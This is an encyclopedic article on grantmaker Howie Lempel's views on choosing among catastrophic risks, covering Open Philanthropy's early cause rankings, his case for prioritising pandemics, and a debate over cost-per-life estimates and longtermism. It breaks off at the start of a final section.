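# Howie Lempel's public views on how to choose among catastrophic risks

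## Who Howie Lempel is and how he selected risks to fund

Howie Lempel is a grantmaker and nonprofit executive. Since 2014, much of his work has been on global catastrophic risks, which are risks of worldwide harm from events such as a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or a disaster involving artificial intelligence (AI). He has held senior posts at three organisations in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. *Howie Lempel on why we aren't worried enough about the next pandemic* (Wiblin and Lempel, 2017), a podcast interview of about two and a half hours, gives the fullest public account of how he chose among these risks. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, was director of research at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want to work on the world's largest problems.

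### Career

Lempel studied mathematical economics and social studies at Wesleyan University, according to his Open Philanthropy staff biography. He worked on US economic policy as a research assistant at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and on white-collar crime at the Manhattan district attorney's office. According to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*, he then spent two years at Yale Law School and left before finishing to join Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and now called Coefficient Giving. At the time it was still a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell. On 30 October 2014, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky reported in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* that Lempel was moving from a study of another foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, to leading the work on catastrophic risks.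 Lempel became the foundation's first program officer for such risks and had left by August 2017.

In 2018 Lempel joined 80,000 Hours as a strategy researcher (80,000 Hours, 2019). He became chief of staff and then chief executive, a promotion announced in May 2022 (80,000 Hours, 2022). He held that job for about six months. In mid-November 2022, after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, he took leave to become interim head of Effective Ventures UK, the British charity that housed 80,000 Hours and several sister projects. The boards of Effective Ventures did not announce this until January 2023. Lempel (2023), in *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK*, said that he would hand over in November and return to Open Philanthropy instead of 80,000 Hours. He started there at the beginning of 2024 as a senior adviser and within weeks became interim managing director for global catastrophic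 risks, according to *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team*, by its chief executive, Alexander Berger. He had left that post by March 2025, when Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, reported that everyone on the leadership team except himself and one colleague had changed. Lempel now sits on the board of the research organisation Forethought, whose *Howie Lempel* page describes him as a consultant to people and organisations working on the transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

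### From a long list to a grant

His first stint at Open Philanthropy is the more relevant one for his method, because the foundation had not yet decided what to fund. Staff were doing cause prioritisation, which meant comparing problems to decide which should get additional money or work. In the interview with Wiblin, Lempel said that they began with a huge list of candidate causes and gave each one a shallow review. For a shallow review, he talked to perhaps two or three experts to learn what the problem was, who was already working on it, which promising solutions nobody had taken up, and what a philanthropist could add. Much of the skill lay in quickly identifying the open questions whose answers would determine whether the foundation should enter a field, and then finding people who could answer them.

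Staff judged the causes by three tests. Scale is how many people a problem affects and how badly. Neglectedness is how few resources it gets, and here Lempel looked mainly at philanthropic money. Tractability is how far more resources would help, and he asked whether there were concrete things that extra money could do. A cause has to do reasonably well on all three, since more money would achieve little on a vast problem that already has ample funding or that nobody knows how to reduce. These names for the tests come from Wiblin, who said that 80,000 Hours had copied the framework from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's early posts use "importance" for scale and "crowdedness" for the opposite of neglectedness.

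Lempel studied the causes that passed in more depth. He went to conferences, got to know the organisations in each field, and looked for groups that should be created or expanded. Sometimes this led to a grant. When a field needed more knowledge than he could pick up in a few months, it led to a search for a specialist to run the programme, which he regarded as much the same kind of bet as a grant. In biosecurity (work to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate), the foundation hired Jaime Yassif. It made only a couple of grants in the field while Lempel was there, including about $300,000 for the first year of a Washington panel on biodefence.

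Two or three conversations are a weak basis for setting a cause aside, and the list of causes was also skewed. In a June 2014 post, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Berger conceded that the reviews were far from comprehensive. Staff had often picked a risk because they already suspected that other donors were ignoring it, or because someone in their network had brought them an idea. Most of the people they could find who compared catastrophic risks also had ties to effective altruism. By then the foundation had already looked at most of the risks it considered the best candidates, so Lempel took over a list that others had largely drawn up.

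### The test of hundreds of millions of deaths

For catastrophic risks, the scale test needed a threshold. Lempel told Wiblin that the reasoning began with concern for people alive now and for future generations. Global poverty had been falling for a long time and most people's lives had been improving, so staff asked what could destroy that progress. They considered climate change, pandemics, emerging technologies, asteroids, and war, including nuclear war. It is close to impossible to observe in advance whether an event would "get civilization off track", so they asked the easier question of which events could lead to something like hundreds of millions of deaths in a short period. They then kept the risks that philanthropy had neglected and could do something about, and biosecurity came out near the top.

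The threshold is high by historical standards but low by the standards of some writers on the subject. In 2017, 200 million deaths would have been a little under 3% of the world's roughly 7.5 billion people. Existential risk is a much narrower category, covering only human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. An event could kill many times 200 million people and still leave humanity able to recover. The words "in a short period" exclude chronic causes of death such as heart disease, which kill enormous numbers of people over decades while governments and economies continue to function.

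The number of deaths is a useful proxy because one can at least try to estimate it on the same scale for a flu pandemic and an asteroid. Its weakness, which Lempel acknowledged, is that it is unclear how deaths translate into lasting damage. Asked whether a pandemic that killed a billion people would cause social collapse, he said that society might well recover, as it had after the world wars, but that no past case was close enough to settle the matter. He argued for caution because liberal democracy, and the institutions behind scientific progress and falling poverty, have existed for only a small part of human history. A count of deaths would also miss a disaster that closed off humanity's future without killing many people. Such a disaster would count under the definition in Berger's 2014 post, which defined global catastrophic risks by their effect on the long-term course of humanity,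 from a dramatic slowdown in rising living standards to extinction.

Berger estimated that natural catastrophes cause perhaps hundreds or thousands of deaths a year in expectation. The number is low because they are so rare, and many ordinary health problems kill more people. The case for working on these risks therefore depended on new technologies, which might make catastrophe much more likely, and on how much weight a donor gives to people not yet born.

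Partway through the interview, Lempel warned listeners that he had no scientific or medical background and had spent a year to a year and a half getting up to speed on pandemics. He said they should take his comments as the personal views of "a novice trying to get to know the field", not those of Open Philanthropy or any expert he had consulted. Although he often says "we" when describing how the foundation reasoned, its posts from 2014 and 2015 are better evidence of what it concluded.

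### How Open Philanthropy ranked the risks

In June 2014 Berger began by sorting the candidate risks into natural and human-made ones. He thought the natural risks were smaller, because humanity has survived them for so long. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 30 such periods, roughly the age of the species, would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Since people are still here, the natural background risk is probably lower than 10% per 10,000 years. Berger added that this inference is suspect, since nobody would be around to make it if humanity had died out. Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, so there is no similarly long record of surviving them.

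The individual cases supported the same conclusion. NASA had tracked 93% of the near-Earth asteroids large enough to cause a possible global catastrophe, leaving about a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an impact over the next century. Volcanic eruptions big enough to ruin harvests around the world were likelier, though still below 1% a century, and nobody could prevent them or predict them well. Antibiotic resistance was a serious health problem but an unlikely threat to civilisation, since people had lived without antibiotics until about 1940. Sources disagreed widely about geomagnetic storms, the solar disturbances that can damage power grids. One consultant feared a global blackout lasting years, while in other modelling about a tenth of Americans lost power for between two weeks and two years.

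Crowdedness then removed two of the most dangerous human-made risks. US donors were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk that drew more than single-digit millions. That left three contenders, in the order in which he would have picked them that day:

1. Biosecurity, where a credible present threat from natural pandemics came together with a more speculative one from new biotechnology. The US government spent about $5 billion on it in 2012, but foundations spent very little.
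2. Research on geoengineering and its governance, chiefly the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which attracted about $10 million a year worldwide.
3. AI, where the foundation's review was at an earlier stage and staff disagreed.

Berger was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who seemed unworried about powerful autonomous systems, and he expected to spend less on AI than on the other two. His post contained the foundation's first published ranking, but the order was provisional and his own. Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI considerably more promising than Berger did, because the stakes could justify work even at a low probability of success. In October Karnofsky still named biosecurity and geoengineering as the top contenders and AI as a possible one. By then Lempel was studying the first two in depth and doing a lighter review of AI.

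The March 2015 update, which the Coefficient Giving blog lists under Karnofsky's name, ranked the risks more firmly. Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority and planned to hire someone to work on it full-time. It considered biosecurity the most threatening risk on its list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". Geoengineering, AI, geomagnetic storms and projects that cut across several risks shared second place. AI had risen in priority since the previous summer. Lempel and a colleague, Jacob Steinhardt, had attended a conference on AI for the foundation, and an open letter that followed it convinced staff that many people with relevant expertise took the risks seriously. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to research, and the foundation was unsure what was left for it to fund.

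Staff based this order on more than danger. They placed AI in the second group even though they thought it might be as threatening as biosecurity, because the field was small and they could not yet see enough places to put money. Their estimates of danger were also rough. When a reader asked what "somewhat conjunctive" meant in the accompanying spreadsheet, Karnofsky replied under GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project update* that it marked scenarios that require several specific events to happen together. Such scenarios are less likely, other things being equal, and for the most uncertain risks he had little else to go on. A ranking made this way is a reasonable guide to where a foundation should look next, but poor evidence of how probable any of these catastrophes was.

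### Why having to spend the money helps

Lempel thought Open Philanthropy was one of the best places in the world to compare causes because it would eventually have to act on the comparison. In Wiblin and Lempel, he said that knowing a real bet is coming imposes discipline. It also forces researchers to ask questions they could easily skip if they had no money to give, such as how much funding a field could absorb and whether there is a good reason, known only to potential grantees, why nobody funds it. The 2015 update partly supports his view. The foundation was looking for at least one "big bet" (a full-time hire or a grant of $5 million or more), and the search revealed how few people and organisations there were to fund in geoengineering, which an estimate of the danger would not have shown.

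But a grantmaker's position also distorts what he hears. Lempel called this one of the hardest parts of the job, because people who want a foundation's money want to please its staff, and it takes a lot of work before they will give honest or negative answers. The potential grantees who know why a field lacks money also stand to gain if the foundation enters it. Having to choose grants imposed the discipline he described, but he could point to few results that showed whether he had chosen well. The biodefence panel had obtained congressional hearings and a meeting with the vice president, which he counted as good early signs. On another grant, for safety training in a student biology competition, he said it was too early to tell.

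Wiblin saw the same exercise in the work of his own organisation, 80,000 Hours, and Lempel agreed. A foundation can use scale, neglectedness and tractability to decide where its next dollar will do the most good, and a person choosing a career can use them to decide where to spend the next few decades of work. Wiblin granted that talent and money may be scarce in different places, but thought the two problems similar because donors can pay salaries and workers can earn money to give away. Their agreement counts for less because 80,000 Hours had borrowed the framework and, as Wiblin disclosed on air, Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.

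Money also doesn't convert perfectly into skilled people. In its review of 2018, the year Lempel joined, 80,000 Hours judged that a lack of people with the right skills was holding back work on its priority problems more than a lack of funding. If money turned easily into skilled people, that gap would have closed. So a field can badly need a good researcher even when it has little use for another million dollars.

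## Why he gave pandemics high priority

Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority among catastrophic risks in 2015, and in 2017 Lempel explained why he agreed. He thought a natural pandemic, such as a new flu, was the more likely cause of a big outbreak over the next several years. In the long run, he worried more about a pandemic caused by people, through a weapon or a laboratory accident, because it could be much worse. The case for that second worry is mostly a forecast about technology, whereas natural pandemics have a long historical record.

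### Natural and human-caused pandemics

Several flu pandemics had occurred in the previous hundred years, most recently in 2009. Lempel noted in Wiblin and Lempel that HIV, SARS, MERS and Zika had also all emerged, as far as anyone knows, within about the last century. This was his answer to the objection that humanity has lived with infectious disease for thousands of years and must have met most of the dangerous pathogens by now. He thought a globally catastrophic pandemic would almost certainly come from a disease that doctors had little experience with, probably one that had spread from animals to people.

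Health systems were also bad at noticing new diseases. Contact tracing, in which health workers find everyone an infected person has met and ask them to isolate, is practical only while cases are few. But most diagnostic tests check for only one pathogen, so a doctor has to guess which one to test for. In a region with malaria, a patient with a high fever often goes home with malaria drugs without being tested. Governments that do spot an outbreak may keep quiet about it for fear of boycotts and travel restrictions. Singapore and Hong Kong had contained SARS, but SARS was far less contagious than a bad flu. West Africa took a long time to control Ebola, even though Ebola spreads slowly.

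Lempel feared human-caused pandemics more than natural ones, partly for an evolutionary reason. A virus that kills its hosts quickly gives them less time to infect anyone else, so he expected some limit on how bad a natural pandemic would get. That limit might not apply to an engineered pandemic, caused by a pathogen that people have modified or created, because someone with bad intentions could try to combine harmful traits that natural selection would not favour together.

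Evolution makes a natural pathogen that is both extremely contagious and extremely deadly less likely, but doesn't rule it out. Natural selection works against a deadly strain only if the deaths reduce its spread. HIV kills most people who go untreated, but only after years in which they can pass it on. A virus that has just crossed over from animals has also had little time to adapt to people.

He also argued that biotechnology was getting easier to use. In 2017 he said it was still incredibly hard to make a biological weapon, or to make a pathogen worse than its natural form, and he accepted that it might stay that way. He offered an explanation for why nobody had yet caused a catastrophe. State programmes had mostly worked on agents such as anthrax, which does not pass from person to person, because a contagious weapon would also infect their own side. A few groups, such as the Japanese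 cult Aum Shinrikyo, wanted to kill as many people as possible but lacked the skill. Success had required something like the resources of a government, and it is hard to recruit enough people to such a project. If a handful of people with moderate training could manage it, the fact that few people want to would offer much less protection.

A pandemic could start by accident, without anyone intending harm. Lempel's example was a set of experiments in which scientists adapted a deadly bird flu until it spread between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours, to learn whether it could become contagious in people. He thought scientists should have to show a substantial benefit before doing research that might create a pandemic pathogen. But he did not want a general ban on powerful biological tools, because he thought their benefits were too large and someone would develop them anyway.

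### The 1918 flu and the worst case

The 1918 flu was Lempel's main evidence that a natural pandemic could reach the foundation's threshold of hundreds of millions of deaths. He put its death toll at 3 to 5% of the world's population, which would be 225 to 375 million of the 7.5 billion people alive in 2017. He concluded only that a once-in-a-century pandemic might be that large. Experts disagreed about whether a repeat would be as bad, because medicine has improved but travel now spreads a virus much faster.

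Estimates of the 1918 flu's death toll differ by a factor of about six. Greg Lewis, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford whom Lempel interviewed in April 2020, gave a range of 50 to 100 million in *Dr Greg Lewis on COVID-19 and reducing global catastrophic biological risks* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). A 2018 reassessment by Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, based on records from 13 countries and British India, estimated about 17 million. The table shows each figure as a share of the roughly 1.8 billion people alive in 1918, and how many deaths that share would mean in the 2017 population.

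| Estimate of deaths in 1918 | Share of humanity | Same share in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 0.9% | 71 million |
| 50 million | 2.8% | 208 million |
| 54 to 90 million (Lempel's 3 to 5%) | 3 to 5% | 225 to 375 million |
| 100 million | 5.6% | 417 million |

A repeat of the 1918 pandemic would therefore pass the test throughout Lewis's range, though only barely at the bottom. It would fail on the low estimate, which is about a third of 200 million deaths, the minimum implied by "hundreds of millions". In that case, natural pandemics would qualify only if a virus worse than the one in 1918 were plausible.

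Lempel thought a pandemic could be worse than the 1918 flu. The severity of a pandemic depends on how many people catch the disease and what share of them die, and the 1918 strain was exceptional only in how easily it spread. Other strains of flu have killed a far larger share of the people who caught them. He would not rule out a natural pandemic that killed billions, but he didn't think one was likely in the next hundred years, and he knew of no precedent.

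His worst case was a virus that spread as widely as the 1918 flu and was as deadly as the bird flu in the ferret experiments. He said that about half the world caught the 1918 flu, and that the bird flu had a case fatality rate (the share of diagnosed people who die of the disease) of 40 to 50%. Together, those figures imply the deaths of 20 to 25% of humanity, or 1.5 to 1.9 billion people in 2017, which Lempel rounded to a quarter of the world. He added that scientists had probably not made a virus like that, and that nobody knew whether the one in the ferrets would spread among people.

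Both inputs are probably too high. The most widely cited estimate of infections in 1918, by Jeffery Taubenberger and David Morens, is about 500 million people with noticeable illness, which is closer to a third of the world's population than to half. Using a third lowers the result to between 1 and 1.25 billion deaths. The case fatality rate is the bigger problem, because it leaves out people who were infected but never diagnosed. Lewis explained this to Lempel using COVID-19, which killed 1 to 3% of people with recognised cases but only 0.9% of everyone infected, according to the estimate Lewis trusted. The gap could be larger for a bird flu that doctors mostly detect in very sick patients, and a strain that became more contagious might also become less lethal.

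Even so, the worst case easily passes the test. If a third of the world caught such a virus, it would need to kill only 8% of them to cause 200 million deaths. It is uncertain whether anyone will ever release a virus with both properties, and this calculation doesn't measure how likely that is.

### Neglect in a field with billions of dollars

Lempel thought that even governments neglected work aimed specifically at the worst pandemics. The US government alone spent billions on biosecurity, which he said made it unusual among the causes of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that looked for neglected problems. He said most of this money went to public health in general. That spending helps against a pandemic, but someone who cared only about the worst pandemics would spend it differently.

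He blamed political incentives for much of this. An agency that develops a vaccine against an unlikely but terrible disease has to tell Congress every year that the vaccine saved nobody, until an outbreak occurs. Funding therefore tends to go towards frequent, smaller outbreaks, and politicians prepare for a repeat of the last crisis. The response to Zika disillusioned Lempel, when Congress spent months asking why health officials could not use money left over from Ebola. Countries face a similar problem with one another. A severe pandemic could start anywhere and would harm everyone, so each government has a reason to let others pay for the research.

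Advocacy groups can push back against these incentives, but biosecurity had hardly any equivalent to nuclear security groups such as Ploughshares and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Governments cannot easily pay for campaigns directed at themselves, so Lempel thought private donors could fill this gap.

The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense tried to fill it. Its members, former senior politicians and officials led by former senator Joe Lieberman and former homeland security secretary Tom Ridge, set out to recommend changes to US policy. According to Open Philanthropy, the panel needed about $570,000 but had raised only about $125,000 by February 2015, all of it from the biodefence industry, and had already postponed a meeting for lack of money. Lempel attended three of the panel's four meetings and had a good impression of it. Open Philanthropy thought its $300,000 grant probably saved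 the last two meetings.

The grant did not fully match his priorities. The foundation expected the panel to concentrate on defending the United States, and to give more weight than the foundation would to agents such as anthrax that cannot cause a pandemic. Open Philanthropy still renewed its support in 2016 with $1.3 million and later added $500,000. By then the panel had published 33 recommendations, and bills in both houses of Congress included two of its main proposals, a White House coordination council and a national biodefence strategy. The foundation admitted that similar bills might have appeared anyway. The panel, now called the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, lists the national strategy that the White House released in 2018 among its results. But getting a policy adopted is weak evidence that a country is better prepared. The strategy had been out for more than a year when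 COVID-19 arrived, and the United States went on to record more COVID-19 deaths than any other country.

The other grant, to iGEM, addressed future risks. iGEM is an international competition in which students engineer organisms to do useful things, and Lempel expected some of the students to become leading synthetic biologists. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave iGEM $520,000 over three years, including $450,000 for a full-time safety and security employee and $70,000 for a workshop. The employee would check projects before teams began working with potentially dangerous materials. Lempel also hoped the competition would show which methods build a culture of safety among amateur biologists more widely. The foundation worried that running checks for the competition would take up all of the employee's time. It has since continued the funding, including one grant of $940,000 over two years.

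In 2020 Lempel told Lewis that he found it really challenging to judge how neglected pandemics were, because US health security spending made the field so much bigger than most others considered by longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Lewis found it hard too. As a sign of neglect, Lewis pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, which had a staff of three or four and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's. Lewis also said that measures against small outbreaks usually help against large ones. This weakens the case for neglect, since ordinary health spending then already provides some protection against large outbreaks. But it also means that a small change in how governments spend their billions could be worth more than a new programme.

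### What he favoured within biosecurity

Lempel never published a ranked list of biosecurity projects, and when Wiblin asked whether he preferred detection to prevention or treatment, he said he was pretty agnostic. When asked about particular proposals, he liked measures that would work against a new pathogen, whether natural or from a laboratory, and that did not depend on many people changing their behaviour.

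Broad diagnostics fit this description well. A single test that could identify whatever a patient was infected with would remove the guesswork that leads doctors to mistake a new disease for malaria. He was equally keen on vaccine platforms, which are methods for quickly producing a vaccine from a new pathogen's genetic sequence. Drug companies had little reason to invest in either, because nobody could promise them a market before a crisis.

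He also gave a lot of weight to the governance of DNA synthesis. Many companies that make DNA to order had agreed to screen orders for dangerous sequences, but there was little public information on how well the screening worked or how many firms outside the United States did it. Export controls relied on lists of known pathogens, which would be of little use against a new organism or one that someone could send as a computer file. Better rules carry a risk too, because a published list of forbidden sequences could teach people what to make or how to avoid the checks. Lempel wanted governments to work on these problems before the technology matured.

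He was less enthusiastic about reducing contact between people and wild animals, because it would help only with natural outbreaks and would require huge numbers of people to change their habits, with different methods for each animal population. He said that several people he respected in the field thought it should be a priority, and he told listeners not to take his word for it.

Lempel thought keeping spare vaccine factories and researchers ready was a very good idea and wanted to see it happen, but he had political doubts about it. He expected that when a minor outbreak came, people would object to the unused capacity and politicians would put it to work on something else. He thought research that shortened production times was more likely to last. He also would not have started with emergency medical charities such as Doctors Without Borders. He admired their work, but he wanted a planned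 international response to replace the current reliance on whichever doctors happened to be there.

### COVID-19 as a test

COVID-19 appeared a little over two years after the 2017 interview. Lempel had agreed with Bill Gates that a pandemic was the most likely event to kill more than 10 million people in the next few decades, and COVID-19 did so within five years. It was a new disease that probably came from animals, and people without symptoms could spread it. Lempel had singled out that kind of spread as especially dangerous because it delays the response.

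His view of vaccines held up well. In 2017 he guessed that a vaccine for a new disease would most likely take a few months to develop and a few more to manufacture, though testing raised further questions. In April 2020 Lewis described 12 to 18 months as almost unprecedentedly fast. Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. It was an mRNA vaccine, which developers can design from a genetic sequence, and Lempel had wanted more funding for this sort of platform.

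The pandemic did not come close to his threshold. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* puts the toll at tens of millions of excess deaths over five years. Even 30 million deaths would be about 0.4% of the world's population, less than half the share who died in the 1918 pandemic, by the lowest estimate.

Lempel and colleagues also recorded a challenge to the threshold itself. Lewis said that COVID-19 was a global catastrophe in the ordinary sense but did not threaten civilisation, and that no pandemic in history had clearly done so. He mentioned a rule of thumb that the danger to civilisation starts when around 10% of humanity dies, which was nearly 800 million people in 2020. He added that the 1918 flu had surprisingly little effect on history, even though it probably killed more people than either world war. This is a problem for Lempel's argument, because the 1918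 flu was his best evidence that a natural pandemic could reach the threshold. That civilisation carried on afterwards suggests the death-toll threshold is too low to indicate lasting damage, which makes his argument depend more on engineered pandemics.

In the interview, Lempel himself asked about the weak point in this argument. He said he had always been a little confused about why there had been so little bioterrorism. People in global health security had told him to look at how few attacks there were and how many people died of everyday diseases. Lewis conceded that he was betting against the track record. He said terrorist groups had tried bioterrorism and found it much harder than it looked, but he worried that the barriers might not stay so high.

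Lempel and Lewis also discussed who should comment publicly on COVID-19. In early 2020 Lempel and Wiblin had recorded two episodes about it without being experts. Lewis said that 80,000 Hours might have done better to publish less and invite more specialists, and that people without the relevant background should be more afraid of being wrong. Lempel found the criticism useful but was not sure he agreed with the last point. When he recommended the conversation on the EA Forum some years later, he wrote that he couldn't remember anything they had said.

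### AI and biological design since 2025

Lempel's case for prioritizing engineered pandemics depended on biology becoming easier, and since 2025 AI has provided the most direct evidence that it is. Wiblin discussed this evidence in January 2026 with Richard Moulange, who worked on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In September 2025 scientists had used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made the viruses in a laboratory. Many worked, some better than their natural relatives, and the most unusual differed by about 7% from anything known in nature. These viruses are very small and harmless to people, so the result is a long way from an engineered pandemic, but it shows that a designed virus can outperform naturally evolved ones, which Lempel could only suggest in 2017.

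Skill had been the other barrier, and experts used to take comfort in how much laboratory know-how is missing from textbooks. The Virology Capabilities Test measures part of this know-how by having test-takers diagnose failed experiments. Virologists scored 22% on questions in their own specialities and teams of virologists scored about 40%, while the best AI model in early 2025 scored about 45%. Models have become much stronger since then. A written test cannot measure manual skill at the bench, but this one covers troubleshooting that the virologists themselves found difficult.

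The evidence on who benefits from AI models differs from what Lempel feared. His worst scenario involved individuals who might not even have a doctorate in biology. Moulange said that most studies had found little meaningful help for novices. In Anthropic's tests, people with PhD-level training gained the most, and their gains grew from one generation of models to the next. Wiblin's explanation was that advice does little for people who would fail even with it or succeed without it, so it most helps those in between. If that is right, more people are becoming able to do serious harm, but most of them already have some expertise, and still only a few would want to.

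Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2%, in line with a survey of experts, and expected it to rise. The estimate is a judgement, since no such pandemic has ever happened, and it includes pandemics that would kill far fewer than hundreds of millions of people.

Several of the defences he recommended were on Lempel's list in 2017, including DNA synthesis screening and vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses. Screening has become harder because AI tools can produce altered versions of dangerous sequences that standard software misses. Lempel had raised this problem when he asked whether companies should check only for known threats. Coefficient Giving now funds work to detect unfamiliar pathogens through genetic sequencing and to improve the governance of DNA synthesis. It also supports cheap respirators and ultraviolet light that disinfects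 shared spaces. Both should work against an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified yet, which is the quality Lempel looked for. In 2017, though, he mentioned masks mainly as basic equipment that hospitals in poor countries run out of.

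## How he weighs AI risk and future generations

Lempel's argument about pandemics mostly counted deaths among people alive at the time. In August 2022 he joined a discussion of whether such a count is enough to justify working on existential risk, or whether people also have to care about those who do not exist yet. Longtermism gives future people a lot of weight. Several writers had recently argued that campaigners could make their case without it, since AI or an engineered pandemic might kill everyone within a few decades. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, found it suspicious that people who care about future generations and people who don't would have the same priority. He tested the idea with some rough calculations on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism.

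Lifland thought the word "longtermism" caused confusion because it brings to mind plans to influence events a hundred years away. An AI takeover might be only 10 or 20 years off, but longtermists worry about it largely because of everything it would prevent from ever happening.

### The cost of saving a present life

Lifland divided a programme's cost by the number of present lives it would save on average. He calculated that number by multiplying the number of people at risk by the chance of the catastrophe and by the share of the risk that the programme would remove.

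For AI, he used an old estimate by 80,000 Hours that an extra $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. He assumed 30 years of spending, or $3 billion, and used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. Removing 1% of a 10% risk to 8 billion people saves 8 million lives on average, at $375 each.

For biological risk, Lifland started from a paper's estimate that reducing the risk by 1% would cost $250 billion. With Ord's estimate of a 3% risk this century, that comes to about $104,000 per life. The paper called its estimate conservative, so he used $1,000 per life, about a hundred times lower, partly because the same work would help against smaller pandemics. For nuclear war, he assumed a 40% chance over the next century, an average of 5 billion deaths, and a cost of $25 billion to reduce the risk by 1%, which comes to $1,250 per life.

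| Type of work | Rough cost per present life saved |
|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | $125 to $1,250 |
| AI | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 (per equivalent of a human life) |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health | $4,500 |

The global health figure came from GiveWell. The animal welfare figure relied on a rough estimate that such work does about ten times as much good per dollar. The range in the top row came from a proposal for a fund that would pay $100 million to $1 billion for each 0.01 percentage points of existential risk removed. One commenter objected that somebody's willingness to pay this price didn't show whether anyone could deliver the reduction.

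Lifland thought many of these numbers could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100. He therefore treated the causes as roughly equal for someone who cares only about present people, and concluded that strongly prioritizing existential risk may require caring about future people.

The order of the rows is not very reliable. Lifland meant to treat nuclear and biological risk as equally tractable, but his $1,000 figure for biology implies that a 1% reduction costs only about $2.4 billion, a tenth of what he assumed for nuclear war. If he had used $2.4 billion for both, nuclear work would have cost $120 per life, about an eighth as much as biological work. He was also unsure whether 80,000 Hours had meant 1% of the AI risk or a full percentage point. The second reading would lower the AI figure to $37.50. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, thought the 80,000 Hours estimate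 was much too optimistic. The calculations also overstate how many present lives the work would save, because they spread the danger over a century in which most of today's 8 billion people will die of something else.

### The world that ends in 1,000 years

Lifland also discussed a tweet in which Lempel said he probably wouldn't work on existential risk if he knew the world would end in 1,000 years. Lempel was replying to a tweet by Alyssa Vance about whether the debate over longtermism was merely academic.

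To Lifland, this implied that Lempel was fairly pessimistic about tractability. A thousand years is more than ten generations, so if each is as large as the present one and counts equally, preventing extinction now saves more than ten times as many lives for the same money. The cost would fall from $375 to less than $38 for AI, and from $1,000 to less than $100 for biological risk. It would fall less for nuclear war, which Lifland expected humanity to survive in most cases. AI work would then be at least 12 times cheaper than animal welfare and 120 times cheaper than global health. Someone who would still choose another cause seemed to believe that money spent on existential risk achieves much less than Lifland had assumed.

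Lempel denied this in *All of Howie_Lempel's Comments + Replies*, writing that his guess about tractability was not particularly pessimistic. He asked readers not to put much weight on a tweet he had given "approximately one Reply Tweet's worth of effort". He wasn't sure he still endorsed it, or that it had allowed for the size of future generations. If people create digital minds whose welfare matters morally, the coming century could contain many more beings than are alive now. He was more comfortable saying that he probably wouldn't work on existential risk if the future held only about ten times as many beings as the present, or were worth only about ten times as much.

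The new claim raises the same puzzle, because a factor of ten is enough to put AI well ahead in Lifland's table. This is partly explained by Lempel rating the alternatives more highly than Lifland did. He gave more weight to how bad life in a factory farm is, and probably to chickens, and he thought the very best global health projects did more good per dollar than GiveWell's charities. These differences could easily be large enough to erase AI's advantage, which would disappear if animal welfare work were 12 times better than Lifland assumed. Another commenter, who counted a chicken for twice as much as a human, rated campaigns to change how companies treat chickens as 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's fund.

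Lempel's other reasons were personal. Animal welfare and global poverty motivated him more than existential risk did, and his experience at the time he switched was probably more relevant to them. So the case for existential risk had to be pretty strong before he would spend his career on it. He also said the tweet was about what he would do, which might differ from what he ought to do.

### Diminishing returns

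Lempel agreed with Lifland's overall message and with much of a comment by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, which Lempel was then running. Todd thought the discussion had neglected diminishing returns. He had calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities if it cost less than $234 billion. Because the world was spending under $300 million a year on the most important work, he thought the first point might cost only $10 billion, making it over 20 times cheaper than those charities. The next might cost $100 billion or more, which would remove most of the advantage.

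A new donor funds work at the end of this sequence. Todd expected total spending over the next few decades to reach at least tens of billions of dollars, and guessed that returns at that point would be 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. A donor who cared only about present people could then reasonably buy malaria nets instead. Lempel also guessed that the average dollar spent on existential risk did more than the next one would. He said he was "wildly uncertain" about the next dollar, but found Todd's figures and those in the proposal for a fund plausible.

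Todd thinks making existential risk the top priority probably requires valuing future generations 10 to 100 times as much as the present one, or more. This is compatible with Lempel's remark that a factor of ten would probably not be enough for him. Neither of them needed strong longtermism, the more demanding view that we should evaluate our choices today mainly by their effects on the far future.

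### Two choices that may depend on future people

Lempel also listed two choices within the field that may depend on how much a person values future generations.

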